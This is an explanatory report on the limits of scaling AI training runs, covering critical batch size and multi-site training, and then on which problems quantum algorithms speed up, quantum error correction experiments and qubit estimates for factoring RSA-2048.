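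Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figure of 4 million tokens now looks low. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly. They saved a model partway through training, continued from that point with batches of different sizes, and looked for the largest batch that had not made the model noticeably worse after 2 billion more tokens. For models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, this size started near zero, rose quickly during training and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. A common shortcut, estimating the critical batch size from gradient noise, gave values several orders of magnitude too low.

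They then used these measurements to train a model with 1 billion weights, starting with batches of about 4 million tokens and doubling the batch size twice during training. The model needed 43% fewer updates than one trained with the smaller batch throughout. Its final error on the training data was slightly lower, but it did slightly worse on a set of question-answering tasks. A third model, trained with 17 million tokens per batch from the start, needed 75% fewer updates but finished with slightly higher error than the other two.

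Other studies suggest that the critical batch size keeps growing with the amount of training data. Bergsma and colleagues quote a formula from Zhang and colleagues, who allowed 20% more data than the minimum:

B_crit = 22.91 × D^0.47

where D is the number of training tokens. For 10 trillion tokens, this gives about 30 million tokens per batch. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to a single model with 302 million weights, but both groups found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on the size of the model.

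Several papers from 2026 also support larger batches:

- In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), batches of up to 2 million tokens were still below the critical size in runs of only 10.4 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues' formula would give 1.2 million, although the training methods differ.
- Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that McCandlish's formula fails under a now common schedule that keeps the size of the adjustments constant for most of the run. Small batches need less data at first, but larger ones overtake them as the model improves. They fitted their replacement formula to models with up to 1 billion weights.
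- Tao and colleagues trained a model with 23 billion weights, of which each token used 3.2 billion, and raised the batch in stages from 1 million to 25 million tokens. They report no matching run with small batches, so it is unclear whether the large ones used data less efficiently.

*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) confirms that data matter much more than model size, but also shows how uncertain the forecasts are. Schaipp's formula estimates the optimal batch, the one that gives the best model for a fixed amount of data. For 10 trillion tokens, it gives 15 million tokens per batch, while an older formula from the Chinese company DeepSeek gives about 76 million. Schaipp warns that it is unclear how well such formulas carry over to other training setups, and that a different optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) may allow larger batches.

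The batch size enters both the bandwidth and latency formulas as (b/L)², so these differences have large effects. With everything else unchanged, the limits become:

| Tokens per batch | Basis | Utilisation falls at about | Latency bound at good utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumption | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 17 million | Merrill and colleagues' measurements | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
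| 30 million | Zhang and colleagues' formula at 10 trillion tokens | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10³² FLOP |

The last two rows rely on a long extrapolation. By the rule of 20 tokens per weight, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would train about 13 trillion weights, nearly 2,000 times as many as in the largest model Merrill and colleagues measured. It would also use 260 trillion tokens, far more than any of these experiments used. If the critical batch size kept growing with the data, the limits would be higher. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's most optimistic scenario, latency allows 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, a run that would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. If the critical batch size levels off, as Merrill and colleagues observed, the number of updates must grow in proportion to the data.

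Batches also have a maximum useful size in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the scores of its answers. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), moderate increases in batch size reduced the number of updates without requiring more samples. This pattern did not hold for batches of 2,048 and 4,096 prompts, with eight answers to each.

### How close the largest runs are

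According to Epoch AI, Grok 4 is still the largest training run of known size. It used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 40 times less than the run at which utilisation starts to fall in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main scenario, and more than 5,000 times less than their latency bound.

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and larger runs have probably taken place since. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still listed as the largest AI data centre in November 2026, could perform about that many operations in three months if its 1.5 million H100-equivalents ran at 40% of peak 16-bit speed.

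That is only a factor of four below the bandwidth limit for batches of 4 million tokens, and fivefold annual growth would close the gap before the end of 2027. With batches of 17 million tokens, the same growth would take until about the middle of 2029. Longer runs also leave more room below the limits, which rise with the square of the run's length. A nine-month run performs three times as much computation as a three-month run on the same chips, but its limits are nine times higher.

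### Training across distant sites

Developers can also use more power than a single site can supply by training one model across several sites. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were trained across multiple clusters of chips.

Distance slows some of the four methods much more than others. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. Tensor parallelism requires four exchanges per block, so over that distance a model with 100 blocks would spend at least 2 seconds on signal delays for every microbatch. Data parallelism needs only one round of exchanges per update, so it is the natural way to connect distant sites.

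Bandwidth is a larger problem for data parallelism. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion weights and exchange 2 bytes per weight after every update. Each exchange would take 16 seconds over a link that carries a trillion bits per second. Exchanging data only once every 100 updates would reduce the average to 0.16 seconds per update.

Google DeepMind published a method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023. Each site makes many updates to its own copy of the model, using its own share of the data. The sites then average their changes, apply the result to a common copy and continue from there. In the original experiments, on models with up to 400 million weights, eight groups of chips that synchronised every 500 updates did about as well as groups that synchronised after every update, and exchanged 500 times less data.

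In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, over the internet. It trained the model on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 servers at once across three continents. The servers synchronised every 100 updates and compressed the data they sent, which cut traffic about 400-fold. The servers spent 83% of the time computing when spread across continents, and 96% when all of them were in the United States. Training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/8,000 as much as Grok 4.

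Infrequent synchronisation reduces the traffic between sites, but each site must still make its updates one after another. Adding sites raises the latency bound only if averaging their separate work is nearly as useful as training with a larger batch. The small DiLoCo experiments suggest that it can be, but neither they nor INTELLECT-1 tested this on a model close to the frontier.

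## Which problems quantum algorithms speed up, and by how much

Adding processors, or whole sites, divides the steps of a calculation among more machines but rarely reduces the total number of steps. A quantum computer can solve some problems in far fewer steps. The reduction is enormous for factoring large numbers. Searching unsorted possibilities takes roughly the square root of the number of steps an ordinary computer needs, and most everyday computing has no known quantum speedup.

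### Qubits, gates and measurement

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, has two numbers called amplitudes, a for the value 0 and b for the value 1, with |a|² + |b|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and afterwards the qubit has the measured value. If neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in a superposition. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex.

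Gates change the amplitudes. The Hadamard gate turns a qubit with the value 0 into one with amplitude 1/√2 for both 0 and 1, so a measurement would give either value with equal probability. It turns a qubit with the value 1 into one with amplitudes 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. If the gate acts twice on a qubit that starts at 0, the two contributions to the final amplitude for 1 are 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. The contributions to the amplitude for 0 are 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 1, so a measurement always gives 0. Quantum algorithms depend on this cancelling and reinforcing, which is called interference.

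A group of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. Suppose two qubits have amplitude 1/√2 for 00 and for 11, and zero for 01 and 10. When measured, each qubit gives a random result, but the two always agree. Such qubits are entangled, meaning that describing each qubit separately cannot reproduce their joint state. Without entanglement, 2n amplitudes would describe n qubits, and an ordinary computer could easily keep track of them.

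Three hundred qubits have about 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, but measuring them gives only 300 bits. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vast World of Quantum Advantage* that, by a theorem called Holevo's bound, nobody can reliably retrieve more than about n bits from n qubits.

A quantum computer can apply a calculation to a superposition of every possible input, but a measurement then gives only one random input and its result, which is no better than guessing on an ordinary computer. Jaques and Rattew (2023) call the idea that a quantum computer performs all possible computations at once a "classic misunderstanding" in *QRAM*. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel without knowing in advance which answers are wrong.

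### Factoring

In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm for factoring integers. His paper *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* proves that the number of steps is polynomial in the number of digits of the integer being factored.

The method turns factoring into the problem of finding a period. For 253, the number in the small time-lock puzzle, one can start with 2. The remainders of its powers after division by 253 first return to 1 at the 110th power, so the period is 110 and 2¹¹⁰ − 1 is a multiple of 253. That number also equals (2⁵⁵ − 1)(2⁵⁵ + 1). Since 2⁵⁵ leaves a remainder of 208, these two factors leave remainders of 207 and 209. The largest number that divides both 207 and 253 is 23, and the largest that divides both 209 and 253 is 11, which gives 253 = 11 × 23. Some starting numbers don't work, in which case one tries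 another. An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period, which can have hundreds of digits when the number to factor does.

The quantum computer finds the period as follows:

1. It puts 16 qubits into an equal superposition of all the exponents from 0 to 65,535.
2. In a second set of qubits, it calculates the remainder of 2 raised to each exponent. This entangles the two sets.
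3. Measuring the second set gives a random remainder, say 8. The first set now contains only the exponents that produce 8, which are 3, 113, 223 and so on. Measuring them at this point would give one at random and reveal nothing about the spacing.
4. A series of gates called the quantum Fourier transform combines the amplitudes of these exponents. For most possible results the contributions cancel. They reinforce each other only near multiples of 65,536/110, or about 595.8.
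5. A measurement then gives, for example, 1,787, which is about three times 595.8. The fraction 1,787/65,536 is very close to 3/110, and an ordinary computer can work out the 110 from it. Some results give only a divisor of the period, so the procedure may need a few runs.

According to the written lecture *Shor's Quantum Factoring Algorithm*, the number of steps the algorithm needs to factor a number N grows as (log N)²(log log N)(log log log N). For a 2,048-bit number, a common size in RSA encryption, this is about 160 million steps, ignoring constant factors. The best practical classical method, the number field sieve, takes roughly exp(1.92 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)) steps, or about 10³⁵. Doubling the number of bits multiplies the quantum count by about 4.5 and the classical count by almost a trillion. This speedup is usually called exponential, although the classical count grows somewhat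 more slowly than an exponential in the number of bits.

Nobody has proved that ordinary computers cannot factor quickly. The programmer geohot (2026), in *Polynomial Time Factoring Algorithm*, expects AI to find a fast classical method and suspects that ordinary computers can match quantum ones on every problem. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company already had a fast classical factoring method, but America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) reports that no lab had published one by 28 November. Scott Aaronson, whose blog had helped spread the rumours, wrote that the breakthrough he had specific information about posed no imminent danger to encryption in use. Some people traced the rumours to new Google papers, but an industry expert quoted in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) says these only establish the running time of the number field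 sieve without relying on unproven assumptions.

Theory has advanced faster than practice. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) proves that an algorithm without random choices can factor N in fewer steps than any fixed power of N. The previous best such algorithm took about N^(1/5) steps. The new bound can still be far above a polynomial in the number of digits. The largest RSA challenge number factored by September 2026 was the 896-bit RSA-896, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). By the formula above, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896.

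### Simulating quantum systems

Chemists and physicists want to predict the behavior of electrons and atoms, which follow the same rules as qubits. An ordinary computer may need 2⁵⁰ amplitudes to describe 50 particles that each have two possible states. At 16 bytes each, the amplitudes would fill 18 petabytes, and each additional particle would double the total. A quantum computer needs only 50 qubits to represent the same particles.

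To simulate how the system changes, the quantum computer divides time into short slices and, in each slice, applies a gate for each interaction in turn. This introduces a small error because in nature all the interactions act at once, but with r slices the error shrinks in proportion to 1/r or faster. For a row of 50 particles that affect only their neighbours, 1,000 slices take 49,000 two-qubit gates. The slices must run one after another, so simulating a longer period takes more time.

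Quantum computers can simulate quantum systems exponentially faster than general classical methods can, but many systems have little entanglement, which makes them much easier to simulate classically. Huang and colleagues note that finding a system's lowest possible energy is probably hard even for quantum computers. A quantum computer can easily find a state whose energy no small change can lower, which is the kind of state a system reaches in a cold environment. This task is provably hard for classical computers unless they can efficiently do everything that quantum computers can.

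### Grover's search

Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm applies to far more problems, but the gain is smaller. Suppose one of N possibilities is correct and the only way to find it is to check them. An ordinary computer needs N/2 checks on average, while Grover's algorithm needs about (π/4)√N. For a million possibilities, that is about 785 checks instead of 500,000.

Grover's algorithm starts by giving each of the N possibilities an amplitude of 1/√N. Zalka, in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, lists four operations in each step. The first, the check, reverses the sign of the correct answer's amplitude, and the other three together reflect every amplitude about the average. With four possibilities, each amplitude starts at 1/2. The check changes the correct one to −1/2, which lowers the average to 1/4. The reflection then replaces each amplitude v with 2 × 1/4 − v, which gives 0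 for the three wrong answers and 1 for the correct one, so a single check is enough.

With a larger number of possibilities, N, each early step adds about 2/√N to the correct answer's amplitude, so the number of steps needed grows with √N. The probability of success after T steps is about sin²((2T + 1)/√N), which falls again if the computer continues for too long. With a million possibilities, the probability is almost 1 after 785 steps and almost 0 after 1,571.

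No quantum algorithm can search N candidates with fewer checks than Grover's algorithm. The proof compares the computer's state with and without a correct answer. Each check can separate the two states only through the amplitude on the correct answer, and the computer has to spread its amplitude over all N candidates. Zalka shows that after T checks, the squared distances between the two states add up to at most 4T² over all N possible positions of the answer. Identifying the answer with certainty requires a total of about 2N, so T must be at least about √(N/2). A refinement of this argument raises the minimum to exactly the number of checks Grover's algorithm uses.

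This limit applies only to search that ignores a problem's structure. The logic problem 3-SAT with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so Grover's algorithm takes about 2^(n/2), or 1.414ⁿ, steps. Schöning's classical randomized algorithm uses the structure of 3-SAT and takes about 1.334ⁿ steps, which is fewer when n is large enough.

### Why parallel search favours ordinary computers

A blind search split among k ordinary computers takes 1/k of the time, because each computer checks a separate share of the possibilities. If k quantum computers split the search the same way, each searches N/k of the N possibilities in about √(N/k) steps, so together they are only √k times as fast as one. Zalka proved that entangling the machines cannot improve on this. With k machines, the total in the proof is at most 4kT² instead of 4T², so T can fall by at most a factor of √k.

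For N = 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸ possibilities, and 2²⁰ machines (about a million) on each side, the numbers are as follows, ignoring constant factors:

| | One machine on each side | 2²⁰ machines on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Classical checks per machine | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁴⁰ |
| Quantum steps per machine | 2³⁰ | 2²⁰ |
| Quantum gain per machine | 2³⁰ | 2²⁰ |
| Quantum steps on all machines together | 2³⁰ | 2⁴⁰ |

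The extra machines make the classical search a million times as fast but the quantum search only 1,024 times as fast. The quantum speedup therefore falls from a factor of about a billion to about a million. Error correction makes quantum steps much slower, and if each one took more than a million times as long as a classical check, the classical machines would finish first. A million quantum computers would also cost far more than a million ordinary processors.

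### Loading data, and classical algorithms that caught up

In 2009 Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for certain systems of N linear equations whose running time grows only as a power of log N. According to Huang and colleagues, it inspired hundreds of other algorithms for machine learning, optimisation and linear algebra, many with claims of exponential speedups. But these algorithms need their input in superposition, and their output is a quantum state. Reading out all N numbers in the solution takes at least on the order of N steps, which removes the exponential speedup.

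Many quantum algorithms assume a quantum random-access memory (QRAM), which can look up a superposition of addresses. Ordinary memory sends a signal along one path to one cell. Jaques and Rattew explain that a lookup in superposition has to interact with every cell, and that in most quantum technologies each interaction needs outside control. One lookup in a table of a trillion items would therefore take about a trillion operations. These could run in parallel, but the control hardware would be a huge parallel computer, which could often solve the original problem just as fast. A memory that worked without outside control would avoid this overhead, but it could not actively correct errors, and Jaques and Rattew found no convincing design for a large one that needs few resources. They still expect QRAM to be useful in some applications, including chemistry, where it saves more work than it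 adds.

Some of the claimed speedups disappeared even when the time to load data was ignored. In 2016 Kerenidis and Prakash proposed a quantum algorithm that recommends products to users, assuming that people's tastes follow a small number of patterns. Its running time grows only with a power of the logarithm of the numbers of users and products, while the classical methods known at the time took time proportional to those numbers.

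In *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*, Tang (2018) found a classical algorithm with a running time similar to the quantum algorithm's. To prepare its quantum states, the quantum algorithm needs a data structure that stores sums of squared ratings. If a user's ratings for two products are 3 and 4, the amplitudes are 0.6 and 0.8, and a measurement picks the products with probabilities of 36% and 64%. An ordinary computer can use the same sums, 9 and 16 out of 25, to pick products with the same probabilities. Tang's algorithm samples this way to find a few rows that represent the main patterns, then draws a recommendation from them without reading the whole table.

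Tang considered this first version impractical. One factor in its running time grows roughly as k¹², which is a trillion for ten patterns. Other researchers improved the method and extended it to many other quantum algorithms, which is called dequantisation.

Dequantised algorithms are still slower than quantum ones by a polynomial factor. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap using a number ρ, where ρ² is roughly the number of important patterns in a matrix. For well-behaved systems of equations, the quantum algorithm needs about ρ lookups and the best classical ones need about ρ⁴. The paper proves that no classical algorithm with the same kind of access can do much better in the worst case. The AI model GPT-6.1 Sol found this result.

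For ρ = 100, that is 100 lookups compared with 100 million. But the count excludes the resources needed to build and run the QRAM. The hard matrices in the proof have only about ρ² rows and columns (10,000 of each here), so 100 million lookups are enough to read every entry, and an ordinary computer can do that in about a second.

### Quantum oracle sketching

In April 2026, researchers from Google, Caltech and other institutions proposed quantum oracle sketching, a way to load data without QRAM (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, 2026). The computer receives random samples from a dataset one at a time, uses each to change its qubits slightly and then discards the sample.

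In the simplest case, the data are a table whose cells each contain 0 or 1. Whenever a sample shows a 1, the computer rotates that cell's complex amplitude by a small angle. With 1,000 cells and 100,000 samples, each rotation is 1.8 degrees. Each cell is sampled about 100 times, so the rotations for a cell that contains a 1 add up to about 180 degrees, which reverses the sign of its amplitude. Many quantum algorithms, including Grover's, need this kind of lookup, which reverses the sign for every cell that contains a 1.

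Random variation in how often each cell comes up causes an error proportional to N/M, where N is the number of cells and M is the number of samples. An algorithm that makes Q lookups needs fresh samples for each one, and each lookup must also be Q times as accurate, so keeping the total error to ε takes about NQ²/ε samples. With a million cells, 100 lookups and a total error of 0.1, that is 100 billion samples, which would take about 28 hours to process at a million per second.

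Zhao and colleagues proved that the method saves memory on certain problems in classification, dimension reduction (summarising data with fewer variables) and linear equations. The number of qubits it needs grows only as a power of log N, while a classical computer that sees the same number of samples needs almost N units of memory. The proof does not depend on any unproven assumption, so it would hold even if someone found a fast classical factoring algorithm.

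The commentator amithagar, in *The Currency Drift*, describes the result as an exponential saving in space "with no time-speedup". That is accurate for a classical computer with enough memory to hold the data. Zhao and colleagues say such a computer's running time grows at about the same rate as the quantum computer's, and that it may be faster in practice because its gates are faster. But if the data keep changing while the pattern to learn stays the same, a classical computer with too little memory needs samples and time that grow faster than any polynomial in N.

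The paper also estimates how much memory the algorithm saves on real data, including film reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells. Fewer than 60 logical qubits, which are error-corrected qubits each made from many physical ones, matched the accuracy of classical methods that used 10,000 to a million times as much memory. These figures come from calculations on ordinary computers, not from running the algorithm on a quantum computer. The paper compares the algorithm only with general-purpose classical methods and leaves specialised ones to future work. The film-review dataset contains only 50,000 reviews, which fit easily in a laptop's memory.

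Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026) point out in *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams* that the original proof that the method's tasks are hard for classical computers relied on data arriving in specially structured blocks. They proved an exponential memory saving for data in completely random order, but for an abstract problem about error-correcting codes. Markidis (2026) adapted the method to match DNA sequences in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* and found that the circuits were too long for current quantum computers. The full method also needs qubits that keep their state while all the samples arrive, and a control system that can feed in data during the calculation.

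For large AI models, a saving of this kind would remove few of the current limits. During training, the chips' memory mainly holds the model and its calculations, while the text can be stored on much cheaper disks. Oracle sketching still has to process every sample, and nobody has shown that it reduces the FLOP needed to train a language model. Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a post by one of the researchers, says that the results do not yet imply that the method is immediately useful for such models. It suggests particle physics as a better application. The Large Hadron Collider produces petabytes of data per hour, and its operators may keep as little as one event in 100,000 because they cannot store the rest.

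The post also makes a more optimistic case. It compares quantum AI today to machine learning before deep learning, when researchers lacked the computers to experiment at scale and so relied on methods they could analyse mathematically. Large quantum computers might likewise lead to methods that nobody can yet predict. However, according to *Arbitrary Polynomial Separations in Trainable Quantum Machine Learning*, quantum neural networks with an exponential advantage over classical ones are thought to take exponentially long to train. The paper constructs quantum networks that are efficient to train and provably need less memory than transformers on a particular task, but the saving is only polynomial.

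## Error correction and the size at which a quantum speedup pays

The step counts for Shor's and Grover's algorithms apply to a computer whose gates never fail, but real gates often do. Correcting the errors takes many extra qubits and makes each step much slower, so a quantum computer can need far fewer steps than an ordinary one and still finish later.

### Noise

Heat, stray fields and slightly inaccurate control pulses disturb qubits. A disturbance can swap a qubit's amplitudes for 0 and 1 (a bit flip) or reverse the sign of one of them (a phase flip). Either error ruins the interference that quantum algorithms depend on. Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes billions of gates, but on the best machines with many qubits, a two-qubit gate fails about once in 1,000 uses. At that rate, a calculation with 1,000 gates has a 37% chance of finishing without an error, and one with 10,000 gates has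 a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

Redundancy can correct errors in ordinary bits. If a computer stores 0 as 000 and 1 as 111 and takes a majority vote, the stored value is wrong only when at least two of the three bits flip. If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping, that happens about 0.03% of the time.

A quantum computer cannot take this vote directly, because measuring the qubits would destroy their superposition. But it can use extra qubits to measure only whether neighbouring qubits agree. If the second qubit disagrees with both the first and the third, it has probably flipped. These checks locate the error without revealing the amplitudes.

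### The surface code and its threshold

The surface code extends this idea to both kinds of error. It stores one logical qubit in a square grid of d × d data qubits, with d² − 1 measure qubits between them, making 2d² − 1 physical qubits in total. Each measure qubit checks up to four neighbouring data qubits. Half of the checks detect bit flips and the other half phase flips. The computer repeats all the checks in every cycle, and a program called a decoder, running on an ordinary processor, works out which errors most likely caused the results.

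The number d is the code's distance, the smallest number of errors that can change the logical qubit without triggering any check. Such errors form a chain from one edge of the grid to the opposite edge. If a chain covers more than half of that length, the decoder will usually guess that the errors are in the other half, and its correction will complete the chain. It therefore takes about (d + 1)/2 errors to defeat the code, which gives the approximate rule

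logical error rate ∝ (p / p_threshold)^((d + 1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate. The threshold exists because a larger grid also has more places for errors. If p is a tenth of the threshold, increasing d by two cuts the logical error rate tenfold. If p is twice the threshold, the same increase doubles it, so, as the introductory guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) explains, encoding defeats its own purpose. The suppression factor, written Λ, is the factor by which the logical error rate falls each time d increases by two.

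### Google's Willow experiment

In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (*Nature*, December 2024), Google Quantum AI and collaborators gave the first clear demonstration of a surface code below its threshold. They compared codes with distances of 3, 5 and 7 on Willow, a superconducting chip with 105 qubits, and measured a suppression factor of 2.14 ± 0.02. The physical error rate was therefore a little under half the threshold. The largest code used 101 qubits and had a logical error rate of 0.143% per cycle. Its logical qubit lasted an average of 291 microseconds, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

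The experiment tested only whether the logical qubit could keep its state, not whether it could calculate. The decoder for the distance-7 code processed the measurements after the run had ended. A decoder for a distance-5 code on a separate 72-qubit chip ran in real time, with an average delay of 63 microseconds, for up to a million cycles of 1.1 microseconds each.

To look for rarer problems, the team ran a simpler code that corrects only one kind of error. About once an hour, a burst of errors hit about 30 neighbouring qubits at once. These bursts kept the error rate from falling below about 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle, however large the code was. The team did not know what caused them.

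A suppression factor of 2.14 is enough in principle, but in practice it requires many physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, aims for a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per cycle. If Willow's errors kept falling by the same factor as the code distance grew, reaching that rate would take a distance of 81, or about 13,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. Gidney assumes modestly better hardware, which would need a distance of only 25, or 1,352 physical qubits per logical qubit.

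### Logical qubits and gates on other machines

Quantinuum's Helios, which uses 98 trapped ions as qubits, has much lower error rates. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used a relative of the surface code and measured a suppression factor of about 12. With 73 qubits and a distance of 7, the logical error rate was about 5 in a million per cycle, nearly 300 times lower than Willow's. This estimate is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high.

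The team also tested gates between two logical qubits, which failed about 7 times in 100,000 at distance 5. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding error rate for unprotected qubits on Helios as about 120 in 100,000. The experiment in that paper stored two logical qubits together in 20 data qubits and reached 28 errors in 100,000 gates. Neither result depended on discarding runs that appeared to contain errors.

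Superconducting chips are further behind on logical gates. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) demonstrates three kinds of gate at distance 3, but its simulations show a clear benefit from larger codes only if physical error rates fall by half. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that logical errors fell as code distance increased in selected parts of an IBM Nighthawk chip.

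In neutral-atom machines, laser beams hold and move individual atoms. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such machines have run error-corrected operations on up to about 500 atoms, with physical error rates at half the error-correction threshold. Researchers have also trapped 6,100 atoms at once, but have not yet calculated with them.

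The gates tested on Helios are all Clifford gates, and an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of these. Shor's algorithm also needs others, such as the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. In most designs, each Toffoli gate uses up specially prepared "magic states", which take many extra operations to make. According to the review *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026), QuEra, Harvard and MIT demonstrated a way of purifying these states with logical qubits in July 2025.

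Counts of logical qubits can be misleading because some codes only detect errors. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, describes a machine that encoded 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms with a code of distance 2. Such a code can detect an error but not locate it, so the user has to discard the run. If each step had a 1% chance of a detected error, only about 1 run in 23,000 would survive 1,000 steps.

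### When a square-root speedup pays

Suppose a classical search needs N steps of duration t_c, divided perfectly among k processors, and a quantum computer needs √N steps of duration t_q. Then

classical time = N × t_c / k

quantum time = √N × t_q

The two are equal when √N = k × t_q / t_c. At that size, both searches take

break-even time = k × t_q² / t_c

With illustrative values of 1 millisecond for t_q, 1 microsecond for t_c and a million processors, √N is a billion and the break-even time is a million seconds, or about 12 days. Including the exact constants for Grover's algorithm raises this to 14 days. For shorter searches, the classical processors are faster. The quantum computer is at least ten times faster only for searches that take it about four months or more.

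A larger speedup changes the result completely. If the quantum computer needs only the fourth root of the number of classical steps, the break-even time becomes t_q × (k × t_q / t_c)^(1/3). With t_c still at 1 microsecond:

| Quantum step | Classical processors | Break-even, square-root speedup | Break-even, fourth-root speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 1 million | 100 seconds | 2 milliseconds |
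| 1 millisecond | 1 | 1 second | 10 milliseconds |
| 1 millisecond | 1 million | 12 days | 1 second |
| 100 milliseconds | 1 million | 317 years | 8 minutes |

The assumption of 1 millisecond per quantum step favors the quantum computer. Gidney's design for a superconducting machine runs one Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds, so a millisecond allows 40. Adding two 33-bit numbers on that machine takes up to 2 milliseconds, while an ordinary processor core needs less than a nanosecond. If each search step were one such addition and took 1 nanosecond classically, a quantum search would break even with a single core after about an hour, and with a million cores after 127 years. Neutral-atom machines are slower still. Cain and colleagues assume 1 millisecond per error-correction cycle and about 4d cycles per Toffoli gate, where d is the code distance, so each gate takes about 80 milliseconds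 at a distance of 20.

Published analyses reach similar conclusions. *Focus beyond Quadratic Speedups for Error-Corrected Quantum Advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2021) concluded that square-root speedups would not give early error-corrected machines an advantage, even if logical gates became more than ten times as fast. It found fourth-root speedups much more practical. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) compared a hypothetical, more capable future quantum computer with a single GPU and found square-root speedups insufficient even when a calculation was allowed two weeks.

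The strongest reason for optimism is that the break-even time is proportional to the square of t_q, so a tenfold faster quantum step makes the break-even time 100 times shorter. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) describes gates that act on all the physical qubits of a code in parallel, which reduces the number of error-correction cycles per logical operation from roughly d to a small constant. However, no code allows every necessary gate to work this way, and the remaining gates usually take up most of the computing resources.

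Bitcoin miners race to find an input that gives a suitable output, a blind search in which a quantum computer would compete against huge numbers of specialised classical chips. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, conclude that quantum computers running Grover's algorithm pose no threat to mining. However, Shor's algorithm can break the digital signatures that protect Bitcoin owners' coins.

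### How large a machine could break RSA?

Shor's algorithm gives such a large speedup that slow steps hardly matter, and the main question is how many qubits it needs. In 2019 Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney estimated that fewer than a million qubits could do it in less than a week, under the same hardware assumptions, including an error rate of 0.1% and a cycle of 1 microsecond.

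Most of the saving comes from three changes. The first is a way to calculate with remainders. The number 99 leaves a remainder of 8 after division by 13 and 14 after division by 17, and no other number below 221 leaves both. The computer can therefore work with one small remainder at a time instead of holding a 2,048-bit number, an approach that Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher published in 2024. Gidney's version adds up only the leading digits of the result. It also packs idle logical qubits into a third of the usual space and uses a more compact method to prepare magic states. The total breaks down as follows:

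| Part of the machine | Logical qubits | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|
| Dense storage for idle qubits | 1,280 | 550,400 |
| Ordinary storage for active qubits | 131 | 177,112 |
| Space for gates and magic states | – | 170,352 |
| Total | | 897,864 |

One run takes about 12 hours, and the method needs about nine runs on average. Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware.

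Three estimates from 2026 do change them. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) uses LDPC codes, a newer family that packs many logical qubits into one block but requires connections between distant qubits. Cain and colleagues (2026) use similar codes with neutral atoms, which can be moved next to each other to interact. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) uses superconducting circuits in which bit flips are very rare, so the code has to correct only phase flips.

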